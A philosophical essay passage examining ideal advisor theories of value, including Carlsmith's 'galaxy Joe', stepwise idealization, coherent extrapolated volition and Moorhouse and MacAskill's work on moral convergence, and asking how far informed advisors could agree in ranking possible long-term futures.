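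Carlsmith asks what is valuable relative to a person, which includes more than the person's own good, so his question applies directly to anyone choosing between futures. Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but this doesn't settle whether he should agree now, because other processes would make him want to eat bricks. Galaxy Joe may see something very precious that Joe can't, or he may have changed so much that his wants no longer have anything to do with Joe.

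Galaxy Joe's use of the word "happiness" does not help much. Rubin (2009) argues that transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits, would change the meaning of familiar aims in ways we may not now be able to comprehend. People who say they want their descendants to be happier could end up supporting something they would not recognise as happiness. Rubin sees something nihilistic in a readiness to prefer many ways of not being human to being human. That seems too harsh if some of those ways are better, but Joe has no way of telling whether they are.

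### A dog, an ant and a rock

Carlsmith then asks what an ant would value if it had full information, and what a rock would value. There seems to be no answer for the rock. It wants nothing, so whoever gave it a mind would also have to choose all its aims, and could as easily make it love rivers as hate them. An ant's nature would do a little more to determine the result, and a dog's more still. But it would still be odd for someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog, Fido, to imagine the smallest change that would turn him into a vastly more intelligent being and ask what that being would want. If its wants would not settle whether to put Fido down, Carlsmith asks, what makes human beings different?

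Part of the oddity disappears if we treat the enhanced dog as an expert. It would know how much Fido's hip hurts and how much he still enjoys his walks, which would be useful to us. But suppose it wanted Fido to live in pain for another year because his suffering would complete a pattern it admires. We would not conclude that Fido truly wanted this or that it was good for him. The enhanced dog's opinion matters because of what it knows about Fido and not, it seems, because it was once Fido.

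Carlsmith describes this as more of a hazy sense than a precise objection. We can make it more precise as an argument about the opaque future:

1. An advisor's wants can rank a future only if the advisor understands the goods in it.
2. Understanding the goods of the opaque future takes capacities that no human being has.
3. An advisor with those capacities would differ from any present person about as much as the enhanced dog differs from the dog.
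4. An advisor's wants have authority for a person only if the advisor is close enough to that person, and the enhanced dog is not close enough to the dog.

If all four premises are true, an advisor could understand the opaque future well enough to rank it, or have the authority to rank it on a present person's behalf, but not both.

The argument is weaker against the bliss future, because people already have the concept of pleasure and some experience of it. It does not apply to the familiar future, because ordinary human capacities are enough to understand friendship and good health.

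### What an advisor has to understand

One reply is that an advisor can rank goods without being able to appreciate them. A man deaf from birth may have good reason to pay for his daughter's cello lessons. He cannot hear the music, but he can see that she practises when nobody makes her and that she comes home from concerts too excited to sleep. An advisor might similarly know the goods of the opaque future by their effects on people who appreciate them, and could then remain enough like us to speak for us.

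In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) compares human beings with chimpanzees, who can't understand human ambitions or philosophies, and suggests that our own cognitive makeup "may foreclose whole strata of understanding". He thinks the possibility of goods beyond our grasp is a reason to find out whether they exist.

The deaf father, however, relies on his daughter's delight, and he knows what delight is. A visitor to the opaque future would see no pleasure that he could recognise, and in galaxy Joe's world there may be nobody who feels anything. The visitor would know only that the makers consider their work a very great achievement. But a mind that aimed only to fill the universe with paperclips might see its paperclips the same way, and few people would think this gave them a reason to want more paperclips.

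To distinguish the opaque future from the paperclips, we could let the advisor know that the makers' goods really are good. This works for someone who thinks that informed wants track value, because they can trust galaxy Joe as they would trust a wine expert about a bottle they haven't tried. But a subjectivist can't, because on their view galaxy Joe has no fact about the goods' value to report until we have found an advisor with authority for Joe who would want those goods.

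Abstract knowledge is also not enough to rank two futures that we cannot understand. Suppose a different group of enhanced minds would create each one, and each group thinks the other's future is a waste of matter. An advisor who knew only that each future's makers admire it and outsiders do not would have no basis for preferring one to the other, although one might be far better.

This kind of knowledge still lets us partially rank opaque futures without galaxy Joe, though only by the parts of them we can understand. If the makers of one such future kept a billion human prisoners in agony to run their machines, we could rank it below an otherwise identical future without prisoners, and we would need no new concepts to do so.

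Bostrom's advice to go and find out is sensible, but it does not provide a ranking either. If people enhance themselves to learn what the opaque goods are like, those who return may be unable to explain them to everyone else. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, holds that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that posthumanity is better than present humanity, and that the argument for this, especially Bostrom's version, fails. An explorer could reply that a small, reversible trial needs less justification than changing all of humanity. But if the trial changes the explorers' values, we still have to decide whether to believe their reports of how good it is.

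Understanding the opaque future may also not require capacities that nobody has. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, watch other people's lives, and replay history with different choices. The ghost has unlimited patience, but it is not much smarter than he is and can't comprehend anything his own brain could not. He trusts it partly because it is so ordinary. A ghost like this might spend a million years in the opaque future and come to understand much that looks meaningless on a first visit. Similarly, a medieval monk would have no concept of a stock exchange, but he could probably learn what one was in a year or two.

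Some goods may be like the stock exchange, unfamiliar but understandable with enough time, and a close and trustworthy advisor could then understand a future that contains them. But time does not always make up for a missing capacity. Someone born unable to see colour could read about red for a thousand years and still not know what it looks like. We do not know which kind of good an advanced civilization would pursue. It would be rash to assume that a human mind could eventually understand all of them, and the dilemma remains for any that it could not.

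### Changes that only add knowledge

Another reply is that an advisor need not be similar to a person in every way. Lonnie-Plus knows far more physiology than Lonnie, but this does not make his advice about milk and clear liquids less relevant. If galaxy Joe differs from Joe only in knowing more, the size of the difference may not matter.

This would be a good reply if people's values were separate from their beliefs. Carlsmith describes a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into the component that stores its goals. They could give Clippy any amount of knowledge without changing that component. The informed Clippy would want just what the original wanted and know better how to get it, so the original could safely defer to it.

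Carlsmith thinks that our beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, so we cannot give a person new knowledge while holding their values fixed. On his definition of idealizing subjectivism, a person's values are whatever the idealization produces. We therefore can't require the idealization to preserve them, because nothing definite counts as the person's values until the idealization has happened.

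Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that she too would become an egoist if she read it. If full information includes reading the novel, then it seems that she should value selfishness. After reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes, but before reading it she might see it as a kind of brainwashing.

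We still lack a way to say which changes in values come from knowledge and which from some other kind of influence. One possible test counts persuasion as illegitimate if it would have worked whatever its content was. If an orator could use the same tricks to convince a crowd of anything, the crowd has learned nothing from him. But the test would also count against people's love for the town where they were born. As Carlsmith points out, they would have loved another town just as much if they had been born there, and most of us do not think that they should stop loving their home town for this reason. The test also fails to exclude the egoist novel, which persuades because of its particular content.

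A defender could point out that people can understand something without coming to value it. A musicologist may understand twelve-tone music and still dislike it. So perhaps Joe could learn galaxy Joe's concepts without taking on new values, and then judge the mirror-like machines by what he already cared about. This seems possible, and such an advisor would have a better claim to speak for Joe than galaxy Joe does. But another advisor might understand the machines equally well and love them, and the instruction to add only knowledge doesn't determine which of them to consult. It may also be impossible to acquire some concepts without new feelings, just as Rosati's tactless woman could not fully appreciate her friends' embarrassment without empathy.

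Bostrom argues that some goods that only enhanced minds can appreciate may already be values for us. He uses David Lewis's theory, on which something is a value for a person if the person would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. We may already be disposed to want these goods under those conditions. If so, we could pursue them without giving up our present values.

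This argument is ingenious, but it seems to prove too much. Fido is also disposed to want certain things if given a galaxy-sized brain, and we do not think this makes them good by Fido's lights. The most important difference between Fido and a human being may be that some people want to know what they would think if they knew more, while Fido never wonders about this. A person who cares what her informed self thinks may meet Rosati's second condition, but she need not care what a mind as different from hers as galaxy Joe's is from Joe's would think.

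Childhood presents a stronger challenge to the claim that authority requires closeness. Four-year-olds find adult conversation dull and kissing disgusting. They cannot understand most of what makes an adult's life good, and the adults they become will be very unlike them. But we do not think a grown woman is too distant from the girl she was to judge what was good for that girl. If anything, she seems a better judge than the girl.

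Two features of childhood make this less surprising. The girl will live the woman's life, whereas the people who choose between futures will probably not live in the one they choose. We have also seen many people grow up, so we know how it usually goes and can recognise when it has gone badly. Nobody has seen a human being become anything like galaxy Joe, so we could not tell whether an enhancement had gone well or badly. Childhood shows that an advisor can be very unlike a person and still speak for her, but it gives us much less reason to trust advisors produced by a kind of change that nobody has been through.

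### Trust passed along small steps

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggests in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that we could perhaps reach galaxy Joe gradually. He thinks idealization does not work as a definition of goodness but is a useful guide, particularly for people too busy fending off catastrophe to work out what is good. They can picture a slightly better version of their situation, such as one without the risk of extinction, and let the people in it decide how to improve things further. The process then advances by "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next".

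In an earlier post, *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) described a procedure of this kind in more detail. He tried to specify a goal for an AI precisely enough that a machine pursuing it would not obviously bring about something terrible. He did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and claimed only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that met this low standard.

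Idealizing in small steps avoids the serious problem of relying on the final advisor to judge the process that produced her, since she will almost certainly approve of it. Carlsmith notes that someone who brainwashed a man into loving paperclips could also make him grateful for it. In Christiano's version, each self judges the next step before taking it, when its values have not yet changed. Joe approves a slightly better-informed Joe, who approves another, and so on until one of them understands the opaque future. Carlsmith agrees that this is a reasonable process to defer to, including on how to idealize further.

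Approving each step is not the same as approving the whole journey. Suppose it takes 100 steps to get from Joe to galaxy Joe, and each step has a 0.99 probability of preserving what mattered to the self who approved it. If the steps are independent, the probability that nothing is lost is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The table shows the result for other numbers.

| Number of steps | Probability that each step preserves what mattered | Probability that every step does |
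|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.37 |

Each Joe in the chain can be almost certain about the next one, but the original Joe should think that something will probably be lost before the end. Making the steps smaller does not help on its own. If we divide each of the 100 steps into ten, each a tenth as risky, the probability that nothing is lost is still about 0.37.

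These numbers are invented, and the steps may not be independent. If the only danger is a flaw in the method of checking, there may be a 1% chance that the method is flawed from the start, and otherwise it never fails. The whole chain then has a 0.99 probability of succeeding, the same as a single step. Later selves might also repair earlier losses. Suppose each step has a 0.09 chance of restoring something that has been lost. The probability that it is in place after 100 steps is then about 0.90, not 0.37. But we can't count on repairs, because a person who has stopped caring about something rarely wants to start caring about it again.

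The calculation also assumes that a change is a loss whenever it removes something that mattered. But some such changes are improvements, as when a gambler learns the odds and loses interest in roulette, so 0.37 is not the probability that galaxy Joe deserves our trust. To find that probability, we would have to know which changes were improvements, and a subjectivist cannot settle this by appealing to what is really worth caring about. We would also need to compare the risk of continuing with the risk of stopping, since someone who never takes the first step keeps all his original mistakes.

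We could try to make the steps safer by having copies of a person check one another. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that a supervisor could ask several copies of herself to follow a risky line of thought in a locked room. They would write down their conclusions, but she would read them only if every copy passed a lie-detector test while denying having come across any dangerous idea. The test would catch a copy who meant to deceive her, but not one who had sincerely changed her mind, like a reader of the egoist novel, because that copy would honestly deny having found anything dangerous.

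Christiano concedes that even the simplest steps involve value judgements. A person has conflicting desires, and one way of improving her may strengthen some of them at the expense of others, so people may disagree about which procedure to follow. He also thinks that the method soon becomes less useful, once people have dealt with the most urgent and obvious faults in their situation. So small steps might take us to advisors who have escaped war and poverty and had centuries to think. These advisors would probably be good judges of the familiar future, and better judges of the bliss future than we are. Small steps are much less likely to take us to an advisor who understood the opaque future and still spoke for us. Another commenter similarly would trust a wiser alter ego more than themselves as long as it stayed within human evolutionary bounds.

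### Deference as a choice

Having all the facts may put a mind in a good position to decide for itself, but it does not give that mind the authority to decide for Joe. Carlsmith feels the pull of trusting galaxy Joe, however distant he is, because he is not missing anything. If there are no independent facts about value, someone with full information has nothing left to learn from the world, and so has no reason to put off deciding. But the same is true of a fully informed paperclip maximizer, which has no authority to decide for Joe.

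Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has this authority unless the actual person grants it. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the murderous wizard in the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replies that this would be one more fact about his friend, who could still decide how to respond to it. He could reject that idealized self and the parts of himself that led to it.

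Carlsmith supports this conclusion with a puzzle about the advisors themselves. Suppose that a person should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has full information. If she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in exactly this situation. But she would try to do what she should, so unless she can simply choose, she will keep returning to the same question. If even the final advisor has to choose without consulting another advisor, it seems that the actual person could have done so too.

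Like Baker's argument about deliberation, the puzzle doesn't seem to affect a theory that appeals to desires, such as Railton's, because, as Carlsmith says, people don't choose their desires. But an actual person still has to decide what to make of an advisor's desires, and here Carlsmith seems to be right. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, reaches a similar conclusion about the opposite theory, arguing that even if there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, and we know many of them, knowing them does not settle what to do.

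However, a choice to defer can be a mistake. A patient who chooses a charming quack over a competent surgeon has chosen badly, because the surgeon knows more about how to cure her. So the fact that Joe has to decide whether to trust galaxy Joe does not show that there is no right answer. That conclusion also requires the claim that no independent facts about value make one answer right. Carlsmith accepts this claim, but someone who thinks there is an independent fact about whether the machines are worth making will reject it, and will say that Joe is in the patient's position.

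Another commenter suggests that Carlsmith's kind of subjectivism may be only a placeholder until we understand morality better. People very confused about mathematics might once have said that we should believe whatever an idealized version of us would believe about it. That would perhaps have been sensible advice, but a poor account of what makes mathematical claims true. Carlsmith replies that he used to defend his view in roughly this way, because idealizing seemed the best anyone could do whichever theory of value was true. He now doubts that "just do your idealization procedure" is definite enough to rely on.

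Even if there are no independent facts about value, it is hard to believe that Joe cannot go wrong in choosing between the machines and the puppies, because it seems that one answer might be a disaster. Carlsmith thinks that such choices must create a standard rather than conform to one. He admits that he has no worked-out account of how they could be more than arbitrary picking. He expects that we can at least distinguish them from picking one of two identical bales of hay, because we are not indifferent between the options. But people are not indifferent between football teams either, and their choice of team may still be only an accident of where they grew up.

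One commenter also objects that nobody can choose which hypothetical selves to listen to from a completely detached position, because the person choosing was already shaped by many of the same accidents. For example, a man with a cautious father may trust cautious advisors. Carlsmith answers that his point was only that we should take responsibility for the decision ourselves, and that he did not mean to escape this contingency.

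Carlsmith's conclusion also suits a single life much better than a whole future. If Ines enters the convent, she may become someone for whom the convent was the right choice, and if she does not, she will suffer most of the harm herself. But Joe would be choosing galaxy Joe's world for billions of other people, who might have trusted other advisors, and for any minds that will live among the machines. Even if the choice changes him, that change cannot make the world good for them.

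## How much of a ranking informed advisors would share

Galaxy Joe wants the mirror-like machines, but the informed self of one of Joe's neighbours might want the puppies. A theory that gives both advisors the same authority can't rank one of these worlds above the other. It may still rank both above a world in which everyone is in agony, if both advisors do. So if informed people disagree and none counts for more than the others, an ideal advisor theory can rank futures only where they agree.

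### Acting only where informed wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI far more capable than any human should aim to do what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up together for longer. But it should act on these wishes only where they agree.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred has decided on box A, but his volition is for box B. This volition is close to what Railton's advisor would want for Fred, and few people would hesitate to hand him box B.

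It is harder to speak for Fred if he would want something only after changing a great deal. Yudkowsky calls a volition distant if the actual person would find it hard to understand or accept, spread if nobody could predict what the person would want, and muddled if it is inconsistent. Galaxy Joe's wants are very distant from Joe's. Ines's volition is spread if her advisor's preference between the convent and the restaurant depends on the order in which the advisor lives the two lives. A man's volition is muddled if he would complain about not getting a banana but wouldn't want it once he had it.

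Volitions cohere where many people's wishes agree strongly and predictably, and few people strongly object. This differs from a majority vote, because Yudkowsky thinks the strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates this with pizza toppings. If they knew more, nearly everyone would still want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might not agree on the best toppings. The AI should therefore protect people from becoming paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

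Yudkowsky also suggested that it should take more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them away from a particular disaster. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By the same reasoning, galaxy Joe's enthusiasm would not be enough reason to build the opaque future, but his horror might be enough reason not to build it.

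This rule makes sense as caution about unreliable forecasts. It is harder to defend if informed wants are what make things valuable, because a want for something should then count as much as an equally strong want against it. It also gives less protection than it seems to when there are only a few options, since someone who vetoes the bliss future and the opaque future has in effect chosen the familiar one. In a late addition to the same essay, Yudkowsky decided that rules like this might not belong in the AI's initial procedure.

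### Finding out what is good and defining it

Yudkowsky offers coherent extrapolated volition as a way of finding out what people would want, not as an account of what makes things good. The result might be that people want to replace the procedure with something else. He says that the procedure's result would have no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* similarly says that ideal advisor theories usually try to say what is good, while coherent extrapolated volition is about finding a good approximation to it, though some criticisms of the theories may apply to both.

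The difference matters most when people's volitions don't agree. A procedure can reasonably fail to give an answer. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity's wants may turn out not to cohere, and says that the AI should then fail visibly and safely instead of guessing. Arbital adds that a total failure would be suspicious. Starving people would surely still want food if they knew more, so a procedure that found no agreement probably relies on a mistaken idea of what it is to want something. But if a *definition* of value gives no answer about the familiar and bliss futures, it implies that neither is better than the other, which is itself a large claim about value.

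A LessWrong entry uses extrapolated volition to define "right", and names Railton's theory among its closest forerunners. On this view, what a person means by "right" at a given moment is whatever would result from extrapolating their mind as it is at that moment. If you took a pill that made you want to kill people, killing would not become right, because "right", as you use the word now, refers to the extrapolation of your present mind.

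This answers a worry about the bliss future. If designers make minds that love nothing but bliss, they don't thereby make that future better in our sense of the word, any more than the pill makes killing right. But the definition has a strange consequence when two people's extrapolations differ. If the horrified woman says the bliss future is worse than the familiar one and the enchanted man says it is better, both may be right, because they mean different things by "better". LessWrong accepts this about a machine that wants only paperclips, and holds that the machine isn't disagreeing with us about what is right. That seems plausible for the machine, but the woman and the man do seem to disagree. A defender could say that human beings' extrapolations are similar enough that we nearly always mean the same thing, but whether they are that similar is in doubt.

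We could instead define one future as better than another if humanity's volitions coherently favour it, but we would then have to say whose volitions count. Yudkowsky's procedure starts from the people now alive. Arbital defends leaving out animals, the dead and other intelligent beings on the grounds that the living are an obvious group to settle on, that they could withdraw their support if the project ignored them, and that their volitions could lead to including animals later if that would be right. These are sensible reasons for choosing a procedure that people can accept before they know its results, but poor reasons for a definition, because whether a cow's pain makes a future worse does not depend on who is able to protest.

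Yudkowsky also worries that the proposed procedure could permit torture if, for example, only 20% of people turned out to care about kindness. The other 80% would not vote to have themselves tortured, but they might support a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds, since the rule would not harm them. He calls this a real possibility, but he opposes having the programmers prevent it by writing in their own list of rights, because they would be taking over the world and would probably get some of the rights wrong. At most, he would let someone review the outcome and stop the process, but not change the outcome.

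In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that delegates bargain over the future, as in the parliamentary model, and that if they fail to agree, one of them chosen at random decides everything. Suppose also that 1% of delegates sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, then failing to agree is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to the other 99%. This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to give the 1% all the resources in return for being left out of hell. A less generous fallback would remove this problem, but the example shows how much power a few people with terrible wishes can have when a procedure needs everyone's consent.

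### Why present agreement may not last

In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill start from a claim they defended earlier, that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would converge on a correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated enough by it to reach one of those futures.

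Nearly everyone already values health, wealth and autonomy, but this agreement should weaken once people have plenty of these all-purpose goods. Better technology will widen the gap by letting people pursue their ultimate aims more precisely. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want a cure for malaria. Once such basic needs are met, the best life by each standard will look less and less alike, and each may even come to seem worse by the other's standard.

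Some agreement may also result from pressure. After the US government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against it in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate with others. If people became rich and secure enough not to need their neighbours' goodwill, their views might diverge again.

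Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have so far done very little moral reflection, so agreement now is not much reason to expect agreement after far more of it. Two people who set out from the same place on headings one degree apart will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. On this picture, giving everyone better advice and more time would make small moral differences larger.

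The walking analogy is persuasive if people walk in straight lines or wander at random, but some kinds of reflection bring people together. Two surveyors whose first guesses at a mountain's height are far apart may end up within a metre of each other, because they are measuring the same mountain. People who disagree about the familiar future because one of them wrongly expects widespread famine will probably converge in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. The analogy is therefore most convincing for the differences that would remain once people agreed on the facts, and we can't use it to work out how large those differences are.

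Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the argument that views about slavery, democracy and the status of women have improved, so we can expect further progress. They reply that we judge past values by our own, so it is not surprising that history looks like progress towards ours. They add that much progress happened because mistreated people organised and spoke up. Chickens can't do this, though people slaughter some 200 million of them a day, and minds designed never to complain wouldn't. The inhabitants of the bliss future likewise won't object if that future is a mistake.

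Two groups could share a long list of priorities and still disagree about what should come next. They could work together happily for centuries, curing the easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty, until one group wanted to go on to the familiar future and the other to the bliss future. If the choice is irreversible, achieving either group's ideal requires giving up most of what the other wanted.

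### With and without independent moral truths

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the prospects for agreement depend partly on whether moral realism is true, that is, whether there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If there are, well-informed people are more likely to reach the same beliefs about value. But the truths are then likely to be further from what people already want, and may strike most of them as weird. Perhaps the best future is the opaque one, and everyone eventually learns this.

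People might still not act on what they had learned. Some philosophers hold that believing something is wrong necessarily makes a person somewhat averse to doing it. If so, people who suspect that the truth would require sacrifices of them have a motive not to find out, as when someone avoids a lecture on giving to charity. Other philosophers deny that moral beliefs have to motivate, which would mean people can learn the truth and ignore it, as when someone agrees that they ought to give but doesn't.

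If there are no independent moral truths, accurate agreement has to mean something else. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, it would mean that everyone comes to want what you want now, which is very unlikely. A more sophisticated subjectivist could hope that other people's idealized wants will match his own. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this would be likely if there were one correct way to idealize everyone. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that there are correct answers of this kind, so it would be odd for them to believe in this one. This is close to Enoch's challenge, but the point here is that without one correct way to idealize people, nothing makes different people's advisors agree.

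If each person's own preferences determine how to idealize that person, people can diverge in how much weight they give their first intuitions, which inconsistencies they remove, which arguments persuade them, and how much they are willing to change. They can also diverge after accepting the same theory. Two people who both decide that only happiness matters could still disagree about what happiness is, which of the vast range of possible experiences are best, and what kinds of brains or machines would produce them most efficiently. One might want steady calm and the other an endless series of triumphs. Both favour the bliss future as described so far, but each could think that the other's version wastes nearly all of the future's potential value.

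Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument seems right about the very best futures. A shared human nature is unlikely to produce exact agreement, but ranking a few broad kinds of future requires much less. The two people who disagree about the best kind of happiness would presumably agree that either kind is better than a million years of pain. The argument casts little doubt on that sort of agreement, because it is about whether people will hit a narrow target rather than whether they can recognise a disaster.

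Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish three possibilities: hardly anyone would converge with anyone who started with different preferences; humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs; or a fairly high proportion of humans, aliens and AIs would all converge. They think the second is less plausible than the other two, though many people find it the most natural. Human preferences have too little in common to lead everyone to one narrow target. Something in the world would have to pull people towards it, such as unusually strong arguments or experiences whose value is apparent to whoever has them, and it would probably pull other beings too. If very different beings did converge, this would be good evidence that informed wants track a value that exists independently of those wants.

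### How much of its possible value the future will achieve

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thought that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this estimate to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments in the essay, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after analysing them in more depth.

These figures are MacAskill's judgements, not results derived from data or a model, and his estimate rose about tenfold though nobody had observed anything new about the future. They are also expected values, which average over possibilities. An estimate of 7% could mean a 7% chance of the best possible future and a 93% chance of one worth nothing, or it could mean that we are certain to get a future worth 7% of the best.

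Such percentages raise a further difficulty for ideal advisor theories, because different advisors may use different scales. If the horrified woman's advisor thinks the familiar future is nearly as good as any future could be, that future achieves close to 100% of what is possible on her advisor's scale. On the scale of the enchanted man's advisor, it may achieve 1%. Someone who believes in independent truths about value can say that at most one of these scales is correct, but someone who thinks both advisors have equal authority can only report the comparisons on which they agree, not a single percentage.

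MacAskill is optimistic partly because people who disagree about value may be able to trade and reach an outcome that each thinks very good. For example, people with ordinary tastes could turn our galaxy into something like the familiar future, and people who want as much happiness as possible could have all the other galaxies. Each group might then get nearly everything it wanted. Such bargains can add an option that both groups prefer to an even chance of either side winning outright, but they don't settle which future is better.

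Trade works less well when both sides want ever more of the same resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two people who care most about worship but worship different gods. Because they agree about what matters most, they have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. How well people who are right about value would do also depends on how many of them there are. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, such people might make up one in a hundred of those whose wants grow in proportion to the resources available. Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless those who do care pay. If people carry out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good that trade does.

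People might also do better by acting together. In February 2026 Forethought published *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, an essay by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Suppose 1,000 people each value a rainforest's survival, for its own sake, at 2% of the cost of protecting it. None of them will pay for it alone, but together they value it at twenty times its cost. So informed advisors who agree about something could still fail to bring it about if nobody coordinates them.

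In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse answered questions about the essay series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*. One questioner thought that future people would be so unlike us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse agreed that he and MacAskill had written little about bad futures in the series, and said they had left them out to keep the argument focused. He also described several ways to be more optimistic. For example, someone might not need everyone to share their ideal, because they care only that their own part of the world is how they want it and that the rest contains nothing they find morally repugnant.

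Moorhouse warned against treating a future as barren just because it achieves only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Our world with all the pain and harm removed might be worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best future, and it would still be far better than the world today. The estimate of 5% to 10% is therefore compatible with a future much better than anything in history, though a reader could easily take it as a prediction of misery.

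Another commenter questioned the comparison of the future to a voyage to a small island. If informed people probably won't agree on where the island is, and we will probably miss it anyway, the commenter suggested, it might be better to improve the ship so that it reliably reaches better water. The commenter accepts that the best futures are a narrow target but doubts that we should organise our efforts around hitting it. This advice fits a partial ranking well, because we can identify some improvements without knowing which future is best, though it fits less well if some apparent improvements permanently close off better futures.

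### Five futures and ten comparisons

We can see how much a partial ranking can do by adding two futures to the familiar, bliss and opaque ones. In the *suffering future*, an enormous number of minds spend nearly all their lives in severe pain that serves no purpose. In the *unchanged future*, present conditions continue, with roughly today's mixture of comfort, poverty, disease and war. Like the others, both are stable and very long-lasting.

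Suppose every advisor ranks the suffering future last and prefers the familiar future to the unchanged one, but they disagree about everything else. The table shows all ten pairs of the five futures.

| | Bliss | Opaque | Unchanged | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Disputed | Disputed | Familiar is better | Familiar is better |
| **Bliss** | | Disputed | Disputed | Bliss is better |
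| **Opaque** | | | Disputed | Opaque is better |
| **Unchanged** | | | | Unchanged is better |

The advisors agree on how to rank five of the ten pairs of futures. Only 12 of the 120 possible orderings of the five futures are consistent with that agreement, but it doesn't tell us which future is best. The familiar, bliss and opaque futures could each come first, because the advisors don't all rank any one future above them. The unchanged future can't come first, because the advisors agree that the familiar one is better. It could still be better than the bliss future, as the horrified woman thinks, or worse, as the enchanted man thinks.

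The assumption that everyone ranks the suffering future last is plausible, but idealization does not guarantee it. Cederborg's example involves people who sincerely want others to suffer, and an advisor knows more than the actual person but is not necessarily kinder. If a single advisor ranked the suffering future first, the advisors would unanimously agree on only one pair of futures instead of five.

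We could avoid this by ignoring small minorities. Majority preferences can form a circle, so a bare majority is not enough, but with five futures, requiring more than 80% support prevents circles. An advisor with a consistent ranking can support at most four of the five steps in a circle of five, so the steps can't all have more than 80% support, and shorter circles are even harder to form. If 99% of advisors put the suffering future last, this rule ranks it last despite the other 1%. As part of a definition of value, though, the rule makes the badness of mass suffering depend on how many people mind it. Most of us would think the 1% are mistaken, and not just because they are outnumbered.

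Some advisors might also not prefer the familiar future to the unchanged one. In the familiar future people are healthy and free, but the description leaves out animals. People slaughter more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals each year. If people in the familiar future are richer and eat twice as much meat, an advisor who cares a great deal about animals may prefer the unchanged future. Such an advisor might also think that present conditions are not very far from the suffering future. We could restore agreement by specifying that nobody in the familiar future farms animals, but some advisors might then object for other reasons. In general, the more detail we add to a future, the better advisors know what they are ranking, but the more they can find to disagree about.

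### Whether the settled pairs are the ones that matter

Some of the settled pairs matter enormously, because they concern whether we avoid the suffering future and whether people go on dying of preventable diseases for a million years. But the size of a difference also depends on the advisor. Suppose the horrified woman's advisor gives the suffering future −10, the bliss and opaque futures 0, the unchanged future 3 and the familiar future 10. The settled difference between the suffering and familiar futures is 20, twice as large as any disputed one. Suppose the enchanted man's advisor gives the same scores except that he gives the bliss future 100. For him, the disputed difference between the familiar and bliss futures is 90, while the settled difference between the suffering and familiar futures is still 20.

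People who think the best futures are vastly better than merely good ones will tend to think the pairs of futures that advisors dispute matter most. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that most possible value lies in a narrow range of futures, many advisors may be in this position, each with a different range in mind. People who think that nothing could be much better than the familiar future, or that suffering matters far more than anything good, will find that the shared ranking settles most of what they care about.

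Actual choices also rarely involve only one pair of futures. Most policies make several futures more likely and others less likely. The table gives invented probabilities for two policies.

| Future | With no policy | With policy A | With policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 30% | 31% | 31% |
| Bliss | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Opaque | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Unchanged | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| Suffering | 5% | 4% | 4% |

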